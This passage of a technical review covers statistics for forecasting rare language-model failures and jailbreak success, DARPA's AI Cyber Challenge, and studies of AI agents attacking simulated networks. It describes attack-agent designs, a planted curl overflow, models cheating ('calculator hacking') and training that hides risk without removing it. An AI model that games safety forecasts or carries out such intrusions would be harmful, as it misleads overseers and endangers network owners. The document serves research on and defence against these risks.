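The 3/*n* bound can be much tighter than Good–Turing. After Böhme's first day without a crash, the chance of a crash per input would be bounded below about 2.4 in 100 million, about thirty times lower than the Good–Turing figure. But this bound covers only crashes, while Good–Turing covers any new path, including one with a flaw the success check would miss.

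Both figures depend on how the tester chooses inputs as well as on the target, because *p* does. If a tester enters three million random staff codes into the ticket machine, all of them will probably fail, and the tester can correctly conclude that a random guess works less than one time in a million. But a thief who has watched an employee type the code will get in on the first try.

The bound can be extended to an attacker who samples inputs differently from the tester. If the attacker is never more than *B* times as likely as the tester to try any given input, the attacker's success rate is at most *B* times the tester's, so the bound becomes 3*B*/*n*. After 3,000 failed attempts, a *B* of 1,000 gives a bound of 100 percent, which rules nothing out. The method of Li and colleagues can correct for the difference in sampling if the tester knows the ratio between the two probabilities for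 each input and that ratio has a limit. With an adaptive attacker, the tester usually knows neither the ratio nor its limit. The attacker uses each refusal to choose the next message and may soon try inputs that the tester would almost never have drawn.

### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

Even if future users behave exactly like the test users, there will be far more of them. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict the failures that this increase in scale would expose. For each query, the team, mostly from Anthropic, measured the elicitation probability, which is the chance that a sampled response shows the unwanted behaviour. This is more informative than recording only whether a test succeeded, because a query whose responses were all harmless in testing might still have a probability of one in 10,000. Such probabilities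 can show a trend before any failure occurs.

The forecast extrapolates how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries. For example, suppose the most dangerous query in 100 has an elicitation probability of about 10⁻⁸, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has about 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves with each tenfold increase in queries. If the trend continues, the most dangerous query in 10,000 will reach 10⁻², and the most dangerous in 100,000 will reach 10⁻¹, meaning one in ten responses to it would be harmful.

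In mathematical terms, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability *p* to a score

ψ = −log(−log *p*).

They assume that, for high values of ψ, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ follows a straight line, *a*ψ + *b*. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives some reason to expect this. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to higher scores.

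The forecasts can also show how small risks add up. If each of *n* queries gets one response, the chance of at least one harmful response is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ),

which can be high even if no single *p* is.

The researchers tested the method by having a language model write 100,000 queries asking for help with each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the results on 10,000 to 90,000. Forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. For misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, the share was 86 percent. The method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Across all the experiments, the forecasts covered up to 1,000 times as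 many queries as the test set.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other wordings. In a smaller test that sampled whole responses and searched them for a keyword, the method correctly predicted in 75 percent of cases whether the highest probability would exceed one half.

The forecasts can also help in choosing an automated adversary. With a fixed budget, using them to choose between a cheap attacking model and an expensive one gave the better model in 63 percent of cases, compared with 54 percent for always choosing the model that was better more often. When the two differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79 percent of the time.

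All of this assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution and that attackers do not adapt. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) explains why even the first assumption isn't enough. If one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to comply with a harmful request, a million test prompts will probably include no such prompts, while ten billion prompts in deployment will include about 100. If those prompts work differently from ordinary ones, a line fitted to the ordinary ones gives no information about them.

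They tested the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, scoring each prompt by the chance that the response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the worst case for all eleven models, ranging from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. They propose training the model to make its failures easier to forecast. In two artificial settings, this cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60. They warn that such training can also lower the risk score without making the model safer, for example by moving a leaked password later in the reply.

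The results of repeated jailbreak attempts have also been hard to forecast. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) treats each attempt as a trial with an unknown chance of success. *Depth, Not Breadth* tried to extrapolate its own results with a single smooth distribution of these chances, but it fit poorly. Some harmful requests succeeded on nearly every attempt, while many others rarely did. *Escaping Alignment* (2026), which allowed about 10,000 attempts per prompt on mid-sized open models, found that the success rate did not follow a fixed power law.

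Developers can use real conversations to predict how a model will behave in ordinary use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took users' conversations with earlier OpenAI models and had a new model write the next reply. They used these replies to predict how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour would occur after release. Over three releases, most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate.

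For GPT-5.4, however, the predictions were no more accurate overall than assuming the previous model's rates would stay the same, though they were more accurate where rates changed substantially. The worst prediction was for a form of cheating called calculator hacking, with a predicted rate of 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and an actual rate of 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of that error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one.

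They set their threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 0.003 percent of traffic, which is also the 3/*n* bound for 100,000 clean conversations. A behaviour at that rate would occur about 30,000 times in a billion conversations.

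## The AI Cyber Challenge, 2023–2025

DARPA's second contest for cyber reasoning systems, the AI Cyber Challenge, replaced the small programs used in 2016 with real open-source software and gave every team access to commercial language models. Forty-two teams entered, and seven advanced from the semifinal in August 2024. In the final a year later, their systems ran for about 143 hours without human help. Zhang, Park and colleagues analysed the final in *SoK*, using the organisers' database and the source code of every system. Members of the winning team led the study, with coauthors from two other finalists and from the organisers.

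### Planted flaws and points

The organisers used 24 projects from Google's fuzzing service OSS-Fuzz, including the download tool curl and the PDF library PDFBox. They planted 63 flaws, 40 in C code and 23 in Java. Most imitated old flaws but were newly written, so that language models could not have memorised them.

There were 48 scored challenges. In 16 of them, a system had to search a whole codebase. In the other 32, it also received a recent code change, and only flaws that the change had introduced or exposed counted. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. A system could earn points in four ways:

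- A proof of vulnerability, meaning an input that makes the program crash or misbehave, earned up to 2 points.
- A patch earned up to 6 points.
- A correct verdict on a warning from a static analyser, a tool that examines code without running it, earned up to 1 point.
- A bundle, which linked the proof, patch or warning for the same flaw, earned up to 7 points. A wrong link could cost up to 7.

Except for bundles, submissions lost value over time, down to half at the deadline. The organisers also multiplied each challenge's total by an accuracy factor, which Team Atlanta, the winners, give as

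1 − (1 − *r*)⁴,

where *r* is the share of submissions that were correct. A system that was right 90 percent of the time lost almost nothing, and one that was right half the time lost about 6 percent, so some guessing was cheap.

Proving a flaw was easier than in 2016, when a system had to take control of a program or steal data from it. Now a system only had to make the program crash, hang or run out of memory, and didn't need to write a working exploit. The organisers judged patches more strictly, testing each one against every team's proofs of the same flaw.

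### From a code change to a patch

When the fuzzer could not guess an input that passed a check, the best systems of 2016 used a constraint solver to find one. In 2025, language models mostly took over this task. Only the winning system, Atlantis, still combined fuzzing with symbolic execution.

The contest's logs are too incomplete to follow one flaw through one real system, but a flaw planted in curl can illustrate how the usual parts fit together. According to *AIxCC curl details* (2025), a post by curl's maintainer, the organisers added code that reads a header from a web server's reply and copies its value into a 64-byte buffer without checking the length. A typical system would go through these steps:

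1. A language model reads the code change and flags the unchecked copy as a candidate. It also flags harmless code, so the system has to rank its candidates. Theori's system, RoboDuck, used the probabilities that the model assigned to its own answers, while two others pooled votes from several models and tools.
2. An agent studies the harness, the small program that feeds test inputs to curl, to learn what format the input must have. It then writes a Python script that generates a server reply with an overlong header.
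3. The system runs curl on this reply with a sanitizer switched on. The sanitizer reports a write outside the buffer, so the system submits the reply as a proof.
4. A second agent receives the crash report, searches the code and adds a length check. The system rebuilds curl, reruns the proof and runs curl's own tests. If anything fails, the agent sees the error and tries again.
5. The system checks that it hasn't already patched the same flaw, submits the patch, and bundles it with the proof.

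The fuzzers run throughout, and each side can use the other's failures. For example, the script in step 2 might get a length field wrong, so that curl never reads the header. Five of the seven systems passed inputs from such attempts to their fuzzers, because a fuzzer can correct one number much more easily than it can produce the header from scratch.

Fuzzers can also help the models. A fuzzer might reach the new code with a short header but never happen to lengthen it. Three systems showed their models which code the fuzzers had reached, and could give them inputs that reached the suspicious code without triggering the flaw. The agent then only has to work out what else the input needs to trigger the flaw.

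The organisers' stricter patch test matters if the agent in step 4 only doubles the buffer to 128 bytes. If the system's own proof has a 100-character header, curl no longer crashes on it and the patch passes. A rival's proof with a 200-character header would still crash curl.

### Reconciling the results

Andrew Carney, who managed the contest for DARPA, first reported in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* that the seven systems had together found 54 of 70 planted flaws (77 percent) and patched 43 (61 percent). They had also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted.

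The organisers later counted the planted flaws again and arrived at 63. The numbers found and patched stayed at 54 and 43, so the percentages rose to 86 and 68. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports these new percentages but describes the 68 percent as a share of the flaws found. It is actually the share of all planted flaws, and the teams patched 80 percent of those found.

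DARPA contrasts these results with the semifinal, in which the systems found 37 percent of the planted flaws and patched 25 percent. The rise isn't due to better systems alone. According to *Two-year Recap* (2025), by a member of the finalist team 42-b3yond-6ug, semifinal budgets were hundreds of times smaller and each challenge lasted about four hours. The semifinal also included the Linux kernel, which the organisers then dropped.

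The count of real flaws has risen since the announcement. *SoK* lists 25 distinct flaws in ten projects, and the systems patched 12 of them. In *Hack to the Future*, an account of how the flaws were reported to the projects, Woeste says engineers reproduced 27. The two later counts may reflect different ways of merging similar crashes.

Some of the 27 were not security problems. For example, the maintainers of Apache POI warn users that processing a document can cause any kind of error, so they don't treat an error as a vulnerability. OSS-Fuzz had already found one of the flaws, and maintainers had fixed others before the reports arrived.

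The real flaws were new instances of familiar kinds, such as buffer overflows and exhausted memory. But the systems found them within a few days, in software that was mostly being fuzzed continuously already. Woeste reports that FuzzingBrain, which came fourth in the contest, has since found 62 vulnerabilities in 26 other projects, and that maintainers have confirmed 43 of them.

### What the $152 covers

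DARPA put the average cost at about $152 "per competition task". Carney's slides define this more precisely as the cost of one success, which could be a proof, a patch, a verdict on a warning or a bundle. Finding and fixing a flaw would normally take at least two successes, so the figure is not the cost of doing both.

The $152 cost per success is also hard to reproduce. Carney gives total spending on computing and language models as $359,000, which would pay for about 2,360 successes at that rate. The counts in *SoK*, which exclude duplicates, total only about 430 correct submissions, or more than $800 each. Duplicates may explain much of the gap, since one system submitted over 1,200 proofs of a single flaw.

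Spending per flaw is more informative. Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that developed the second-placed system, Buttercup, reports that it found 28 flaws and patched 19. This cost $39,600, or about $1,400 per flaw found. That is still cheap for expert work, but it excludes the cost of building the system. Each finalist received $2 million for the last year of development alone.

### What language models added to fuzzing

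To measure how hard the planted flaws were to find, Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary parallel fuzzer with 16 processor cores and up to six hours per harness. They ran it three times and counted every flaw that any run found. The fuzzer had an advantage over the contest systems because the researchers ran it only on harnesses that could reach a planted flaw.

| | C | Java | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
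| Planted flaws | 40 | 23 | 63 |
| Found by the ordinary fuzzer | 30 | 4 | 34 |
| Found only by contest systems | 8 | 14 | 22 |
| Found by neither | 2 | 5 | 7 |

More than half the flaws could therefore be found without a language model. The fuzzer did badly on Java partly because Java programs tend to expect inputs with a complex structure, such as XML files. Many of the Java flaws also made a program hang or run out of memory, which fuzzers handle poorly.

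Of the 22 flaws that only the contest systems found, 15 were in challenges that came with a code change. The changes with planted flaws were 163 to 1,407 lines long, so a model could read all the new code and work out what input would reach it. When the systems had to search a whole codebase, they found only seven flaws that the fuzzer had missed.

Some of the 22 required a valid spreadsheet or PDF file, which random changes almost never produce. Others could be reached only through a compression step or with input that matched a text pattern. The systems could work out these requirements from the source code.

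The study didn't rerun the systems with their language models switched off, so the evidence that the models improved bug finding is indirect. Three systems relied almost entirely on a basic fuzzer and language models to find bugs, and all three found several flaws that the fuzzer alone had missed. Two systems used directed fuzzing, an older technique that steers a fuzzer towards chosen code. In the code-change challenges, neither found a flaw that all the systems without directed fuzzing had missed.

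### The seven flaws that nobody found

Two of the seven were in curl. One appears to be a write to an invalid address in the handler for an invented protocol, in the same code change as the header flaw. Curl's maintainer thought the planted curl flaws were straightforward and suspected many current tools could find them.

But a contest system had to trigger the flaw as well as detect it. The input had to be correct after AES encryption and Base64 encoding, and triggering the other curl flaw required a chain of bit operations. Language models made small errors at each step that added up. An ordinary program can do such calculations exactly, so Zhang and colleagues suggest having models check their work with tools.

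A system didn't always need to prove that a flaw existed before patching it. Theori's system analysed code without running it and produced three correct patches for flaws it had never triggered.

The five undiscovered Java flaws were among six planted behind a PDFBox harness. Four of the six made the program hang and two exhausted its memory. The hangs produced nearly identical crash reports, so the systems treated different flaws as one. Once a fuzzer found the easiest hang, it also kept triggering that hang and never reached the flaws beyond it. Every system could write patches, but none tried patching the first hang so that its fuzzer could continue.

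These systems used models from 2025 or earlier, and GPT-4o, o3, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 were among the most common. Newer models are much better at finding and exploiting flaws, so the errors in the curl calculations are probably the most dated of these results. However, a stronger model does not by itself stop a fuzzer from hitting the same hang repeatedly.

### Why Atlantis won by so much

Atlantis scored nearly 80 percent more points than the runner-up. It found only slightly more flaws than BugBuster, which came sixth.

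| System | Team | Points | Correct proofs | Correct patches | Wrong patches | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 43 | 31 | 6 | $103,300 |
| Buttercup | Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 28 | 19 | 5 | $39,600 |
| RoboDuck | Theori | 210.7 | 34 | 20 | 43 | $31,800 |
| FuzzingBrain | All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 28 | 14 | 46 | $75,400 |
| Artiphishell | Shellphish | 135.9 | 28 | 11 | 0 | $57,800 |
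| BugBuster | 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 41 | 3 | 1 | $39,800 |
| Lacrosse | Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1 | 1 | 2 | $7,800 |

The numbers of proofs and patches are calculated from the submission counts and accuracy rates in *SoK*. *SoK* attributes most of the gap in points to outages and other technical failures.

The final had seven phases. Buttercup and RoboDuck kept up with Atlantis at first, but Buttercup's score levelled off after the third phase and RoboDuck's after the fourth. The most likely cause is the network analyser Wireshark, which first appeared in the third phase. Its 47 harnesses took up about 21 GB each once compiled, or about 1 TB in total, enough to fill the disks of a system that didn't manage its storage carefully. Lacrosse's central scheduler ran out of memory and never recovered. Teams sent the organisers only part of their logs, so some of these diagnoses are educated guesses.

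BugBuster kept running but lost most of its patch points because of a bug in how it submitted patches. Its team had made stability its main principle after the semifinal, when build errors it hadn't tested for stopped the system on some challenges. The team had also written the components that chose and submitted patches very close to the deadline, because the rules on duplicates came late.

Atlantis scored in every phase and built most of its lead from the third phase on, while its rivals were failing. Many of the flaws in those phases were easy to find, and the ordinary fuzzer could find most of the ones in Wireshark. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that only ran this fuzzer and a simple patching agent would have finished in the top three if it ran reliably. The conclusion is more credible because it comes from the winning team and gives less credit to its own research.

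Team Atlanta built Atlantis with three separate bug-finding systems that shared as little as possible, so that if one stopped, the others could carry on. One used conservative methods that would work on almost any project, while another used riskier methods that modified the program during compilation.

Even so, Atlantis failed on every Apache POI challenge without reporting an error, and hours before the deadline the team found a serious bug in one line of its code. The line made Atlantis skip files with "fuzz" in their path, so that it wouldn't patch test harnesses instead of the software itself. But the organisers had put "ossfuzz" in the project names used for testing, and if they had done the same in the final, Atlantis wouldn't have patched anything. The team fixed the line in time, though none of the projects in the final had such a name.

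Accuracy also affected the ranking. RoboDuck submitted more than twice as many wrong patches as correct ones and lost 16 points to the accuracy factor. Without this penalty it would have come second.

### Crashes that the systems misread

Some systems missed flaws because their success checks were wrong. A planted flaw in the video decoder dav1d caused an integer overflow, which the usual sanitizer for memory errors doesn't detect. Several teams had included the right sanitizer, but only Buttercup handled the flaw correctly.

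A flaw in systemd, which manages services on Linux, caused a crash only the second time the program processed the input. The organisers ran each input 100 times, but systems that ran it only once got no crash and discarded a valid proof. The proxy program shadowsocks contained five separate overflows that differed only in their line numbers, and several systems counted them as one.

In all these cases the attack worked, but the system recorded it as a failure or a duplicate. The ordinary fuzzer found many of the flaws that individual systems missed because of these errors.

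### Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

A patching agent can check automatically that the patched program compiles, passes the project's tests and no longer crashes on the input that demonstrated the vulnerability. Team Atlanta's *Ensembles of Agents for Robust and Effective Automated Patching* calls a patch that passes these checks plausible, because they don't guarantee that it is correct.

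Zhang and colleagues measured the difference with two simple agents. One was Claude Code, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the other was MultiRetrieval, a minimal agent taken from Atlantis. The researchers gave each agent a working proof and a crash report for each of the 63 planted flaws, then had two experts review every patch that passed the automatic checks.

| | MultiRetrieval | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
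| Flaws with a patch that passed every automatic check | 57 of 63 (90%) | 53 of 63 (84%) |
| Patches that the experts rejected | 26 of 57 (46%) | 20 of 53 (38%) |
| Flaws correctly patched | 31 of 63 (49%) | 33 of 63 (52%) |

The automatic checks overstated both agents' success by more than 30 percentage points. They also put the agents in the wrong order.

Many of the rejected patches removed the crash but left its cause in place. When a flaw sent a program into an endless loop, for example, agents often capped the number of repetitions without correcting the condition that should have ended the loop. Other patches blocked one route to the flaw but missed another.

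Some patches broke other functionality. One agent's patch stopped a crash in the image library libavif but made it draw the wrong colours at the edges of pictures. Another patch changed how a program unpacked links in archives, when it only needed to reject the dangerous ones. The projects' own tests did not cover these cases.

The better contest systems checked their patches more thoroughly. Some tested each patch against several proofs, fuzzed the patched program for a few minutes or asked a language model to criticise the patch. Even so, 16 percent of Atlantis's submitted patches and 21 percent of Buttercup's were wrong. Artiphishell filtered its patches strictly and submitted only eleven, all of which were correct.

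Newer models have narrowed this gap but not closed it. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) tested ten combinations of coding agent and model, all current in February 2026, on the same 63 flaws. The best ones patched about 45 flaws correctly, up from 33 for Claude Code in the earlier test. Even for the best combination, about 20 percent of the patches that passed the automatic checks were wrong.

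The team then had a model choose between patches from several agents, telling it only that each patch had passed the checks. The selected patches were correct at least as often as those of the best single agent, and usually more often. Choosing among three candidates gave most of the benefit. A wrong patch seems easier to recognise next to a correct one, for instance because it adds needless checks or changes unrelated code.

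## Language-model agents attacking networks and software, 2025–2026

The language models in the AI Cyber Challenge mostly worked inside pipelines that people had built around fuzzers. Other researchers gave a model a goal and a command line and let it choose every step of an attack on a network. This approach is close to Hoffmann's long-term goal of a program that attacks as a human hacker would, and in principle it needs no handwritten list of actions.

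### Attacks with ordinary commands

*Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models from 2025 could attack networks. The researchers built 40 virtual networks of 22 to 50 machines each. In ten of them, the attacker had to copy out key files, and in the other 30 it had to take full control of key machines. Every attack route relied on known weaknesses, such as published software flaws and passwords stored as plain text, and nobody defended the networks.

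One network imitated the 2017 breach of the credit-reporting company Equifax. The real attackers broke into two public web servers through a flaw published two months earlier. They found passwords on one of the servers and used them to take data from 48 databases.

The best command-line attacker combined Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 with a prompt that the team had written with a security expert. It had five attempts of up to 75 minutes at each network, and the team counted a network as a success if any attempt captured at least one key file or machine. Even by this generous measure, it succeeded on only three of the 40 networks. Caldera, one of the non-AI programs in Holm and Helgeson's tests, fared no better on the ten networks where the team tried it, and it frequently attacked the machine it was running from.

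The team read the logs to find out why. Depending on the model and the network, 47 to 90 percent of the commands had nothing to do with any workable attack. Another 6 to 41 percent had a sensible aim but were wrong in the details. A failed exploit sets the attacker back more in a network than on a single machine, because the attacker never learns what it could have reached from the machine it failed to capture.

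The models also lost track of information they had already found. The output of every command stayed in their input, and in one run 108 commands produced 54,000 tokens (words or parts of words). One command returned more than 30,000 characters, mostly a list of file paths.

### Five actions and an attack graph

Incalmo, the system that Singer and colleagues built in response, takes the command line away from the model. The model writes short programs that can request five actions:

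- scan a network
- search a captured machine for information
- move to another machine
- gain higher privileges on a machine
- copy data out of the network

Ordinary software carries out each action. To move to another machine, for example, it looks up the target's known flaws, finds a matching exploit in a library and runs it. It then installs a small agent on the captured machine, as Core's tool did.

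The model can also query a database of everything the attack has revealed about the network so far, and an attack-graph service that uses this database to list routes to a given machine. Unlike MulVAL's graphs, this service's graph starts almost empty and grows as the attacker explores.

In the veterinary clinic from the earlier example, the model would request a scan, which would reveal the web server, and then request a move to that server. After a second scan from there, it could request routes to the records server. The model would never need details of how the database exploit works.

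In the Equifax network, Sonnet 4 first captured a web server from which it could get no further. It went back, captured the other web server, found the passwords and used them to reach the databases. Because the model plans again after every result, it can work with an incomplete map of the network, which the POMDP planners could do only with a great deal of computation. However, its plans are not guaranteed to be good.

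| Number of networks, out of 40 | Ordinary commands | Incalmo |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of five attempts succeeded | 3 | 37 |
| All five attempts succeeded | 0 | 28 |
| Attacker captured at least half the key assets | 0 | 21 |
| Attacker captured all the key assets | 0 | 9 |

Both columns are for Sonnet 4, and the last two rows combine the five attempts. Incalmo's successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15 in model fees.

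The three networks where Incalmo failed had to be scanned once from outside and again from inside. The model did not seem to account for the possibility that a scan from a captured machine could reveal more. On other networks, it sometimes stopped after capturing one asset, although the attack-graph service could have listed further routes. This is a serious fault in a tester, because the owner may close the one reported route and believe the network is safe. An exhaustive graph like Sheyner's would have included the other routes.

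### What made the difference

The team then varied the parts of Incalmo on ten of the networks, using ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The choice of model mattered fairly little, as each succeeded on six to nine networks. When the models could not query the database and the attack graph, they succeeded on one to five fewer networks.

The five actions mattered most. When the researchers replaced them with 19 smaller ones, such as reading a file or running one particular exploit, but kept the two services, none of the ten models succeeded on any network.

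This result is surprising because the 19 small actions mirrored the ones from which Incalmo assembles its five large ones, so the models had a usable action model and still failed. Core's planner could produce plans of more than sixty small steps because it searched systematically. The language models of 2025 could not complete such long sequences, and the large actions shortened them to a length the models could manage. Incalmo gives the model a set of tested actions with predictable effects, as people had always done for earlier planners, but makes each action larger.

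A smaller test on three networks supports this reading. The researchers replaced the software behind each of the five actions with a Claude Sonnet 3.5 agent that typed its own commands. The attack failed on all three networks when they replaced all five, but succeeded on all three when they replaced only the movement software.

The experiments do not show how much the language model contributed. The team swapped one language model for another but did not test an ordinary planner with the same five actions. Even small models did well, so the actions and the services may explain most of the success. Anthropic, which employed one of the researchers, also acknowledged that the team had built some of Incalmo's tools with the test scenarios in mind, so attacks on real networks would need new tools.

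### The Canadian study

Mamun, Gaber and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Adversary*, objected that a layer like Incalmo's hides where agents most often fail, which is in getting commands to work. In a project for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, they had agents write raw commands in a Windows office network with working antivirus protection. Starting with control of one machine, the agents had to read a protected file on another. The first attack had nine steps, and the second had ten and passed through more machines.

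The agents worked in three modes. In the first, they followed an expert's plan. In the second, they received background information and wrote their own plan. In the third, they received only the goal and a starting point and had to explore the network themselves. The table shows how many tasks each model completed.

| Model | First attack: expert's plan | Own plan | Goal only | Second attack: expert's plan | Own plan | Goal only |
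|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9/9 | 10/20 | 16/20 | 6/10 | 4/20 | 10/20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9/9 | 19/20 | 5/20 | 6/10 | 8/20 | 7/20 |
| GPT-5.1 | 9/9 | 6/13 | 2/10 | 5/10 | 2/15 | 3/16 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3/9 | 5/9 | 4/11 | 4/10 | 2/11 | 3/11 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1/9 | 2/10 | – | – | – | – |

Each entry in the table is the best of several runs, so it doesn't show how often a model achieved that result. With the expert's plan, three models completed the first attack in 17 to 33 minutes. No model completed more than six steps of the second attack.

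The other columns are harder to interpret because the agents wrote their own task lists. Given only the goal, Sonnet 4.5 completed 16 of 20 tasks in the first attack but never gained access to the final target. Opus 4.5, working from its own plan, failed to obtain the administrator's credentials, which looked like an essential step, and then read the protected file by another route. The share of completed tasks makes the first run look like a near success, and requiring every task to be completed would have counted the second as a failure. Checking only whether the agent had read the file would have classified both runs correctly.

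The same language model that carried out the attack also judged whether each task was complete. The researchers checked these judgments by hand only for the runs with an expert's plan, so the remaining figures depend on the models' assessments of their own attacks.

Many failures were ordinary. In one run, an agent needed nine attempts to install a remote-control program because its commands kept failing. In another, Sonnet 4.5 spent 29 minutes and 133,000 tokens looking for credentials and found none. It then carried on as if it had them, reused an old password that did not work on the new machine, and got no further. Mamun and colleagues compare the agents to junior staff who need explicit instructions. DeepSeek scored low partly because the service hosting the model kept rejecting requests.

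### How quickly newer models improved

Some of these weaknesses were already disappearing. Sonnet 4.5 could attack a minority of the Incalmo networks without Incalmo, according to an Anthropic post that Schneier quotes in *AIs Are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Security Vulnerabilities*. Using only standard security tools, it recognised the published flaw in the Equifax simulation, wrote a working exploit and copied out all the personal data. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 3.5 misdiagnosed the situation and gave up.

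The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked this progress by estimating how long a human expert would need for each of its self-contained hacking tasks, then calculating the task length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time. It has timed experts on over a third of the tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a task length of 16 minutes for Sonnet 4.5, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.

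In February 2026, AISI estimated that the best models' figure was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, growing from 16 minutes to eight hours, a factor of 30, would take about 23 months. AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview within about eight months of Sonnet 4.5's release, and on every attempt it solved all six of the tasks that take experts eight hours or more. Six tasks are a small sample, and AISI had few human timings for them, but the test was clearly too easy to measure the model's limit.

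Task length is only a rough guide to difficulty. GPT-5.5 solved five of those six tasks every time within the token limit, but it averaged 71.4 percent on AISI's expert-level tasks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an attack takes many steps.

| Range | Description | Model | Complete attacks |
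|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | 32-step attack on an undefended company network | Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| | | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | 7-step attack on an undefended industrial control system | Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Company network with stronger security controls | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| | | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| | | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

On the first two ranges, agents started with access to the network and could use up to 100 million tokens. Folkerts, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, found that performance rose linearly with the logarithm of the computing power used, with no observed plateau. Each doubling of computing power therefore brings roughly the same gain, as it did for Böhme and Falk's fuzzers. A failed attack may only show that the tester gave the agent too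 little computing power.

### Zero Energy

Zero Energy is the hardest range AISI has built. It avoids a limitation of the Incalmo networks and most earlier tests because its designers did not deliberately plant a route for the attacker to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models found attack paths without human help and reached the goal in every completed run. An unrelated infrastructure fault ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

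Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. For comparison, Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* quotes AISI's statement in April that Mythos Preview could carry out attacks that would take human professionals days.

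Twelve successes in twelve runs put the true success rate on this network above 78 percent, with 95 percent confidence (0.78¹² is about 0.05). If GPT-6.2 Astra does as well on similar networks that have a way in, and never gets into a secure one, then by Kaur's formula one failed run would cut the odds that a way in exists to less than a quarter of their previous value.

GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, so a failed run by it would have given the network's owner almost no information. The same model nearly completed The Last Ones in a comparison described in The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. A tester could reasonably have taken that result as proof of a capable attacker and then trusted the model's failures on a harder network. To avoid this mistake, a tester needs a positive control that resembles the network under test.

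Three conditions made the test easier than a real attack. OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were switched off, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. According to Thesis9, there was also no security team watching the network.

The lack of a security team is probably the most important remaining limit from the 2025 studies. On its earlier ranges, AISI did not penalise models for actions that would have set off alerts, so an agent could keep trying noisy commands. An agent that always succeeds when unobserved might do much worse against staff who can disconnect a captured machine. By contrast, agents' need for ready-made actions and their tendency to lose track of a long attack no longer look like fundamental limits.

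### Real software and real break-ins

Models have improved just as fast at finding and exploiting real flaws. The security company Forescout tests dozens of models each year, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research* reports that 93 percent of them failed to develop an exploit in 2025. In 2026, half of the 50 models tested could develop a working exploit on their own, and all could complete the simpler vulnerability-research tasks.

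AISI also used several models to attack a staging copy of its own cloud platform. In two weeks, the models and AISI's engineers found several real problems, including a misconfiguration that let an attacker impersonate other users. The system was defended and had not been built as a test. But staff took part throughout, so the result doesn't show what the models would have found alone.

In November 2026, Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that Horne blamed the growing danger on old, tolerated flaws that attackers can now find on a huge scale, and did not think AI had invented new ways to attack.

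Reports of actual break-ins fit this. Three weeks later, the NCSC described a marked rise since September in attacks using AI agents, many built on tools originally meant for red teaming. It said that none of the weaknesses these attackers exploited were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agents made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

In the terms used earlier, these are new instances of known attacks. They are weak evidence about what the best models can invent, because many of the attackers used cheap open models, which were about seven months behind the leading closed ones on AISI's ranges. The routes through Zero Energy are stronger evidence of novelty because nobody had put them there on purpose. They show that a model can find new combinations on a hardened network, but the individual techniques may all be familiar.

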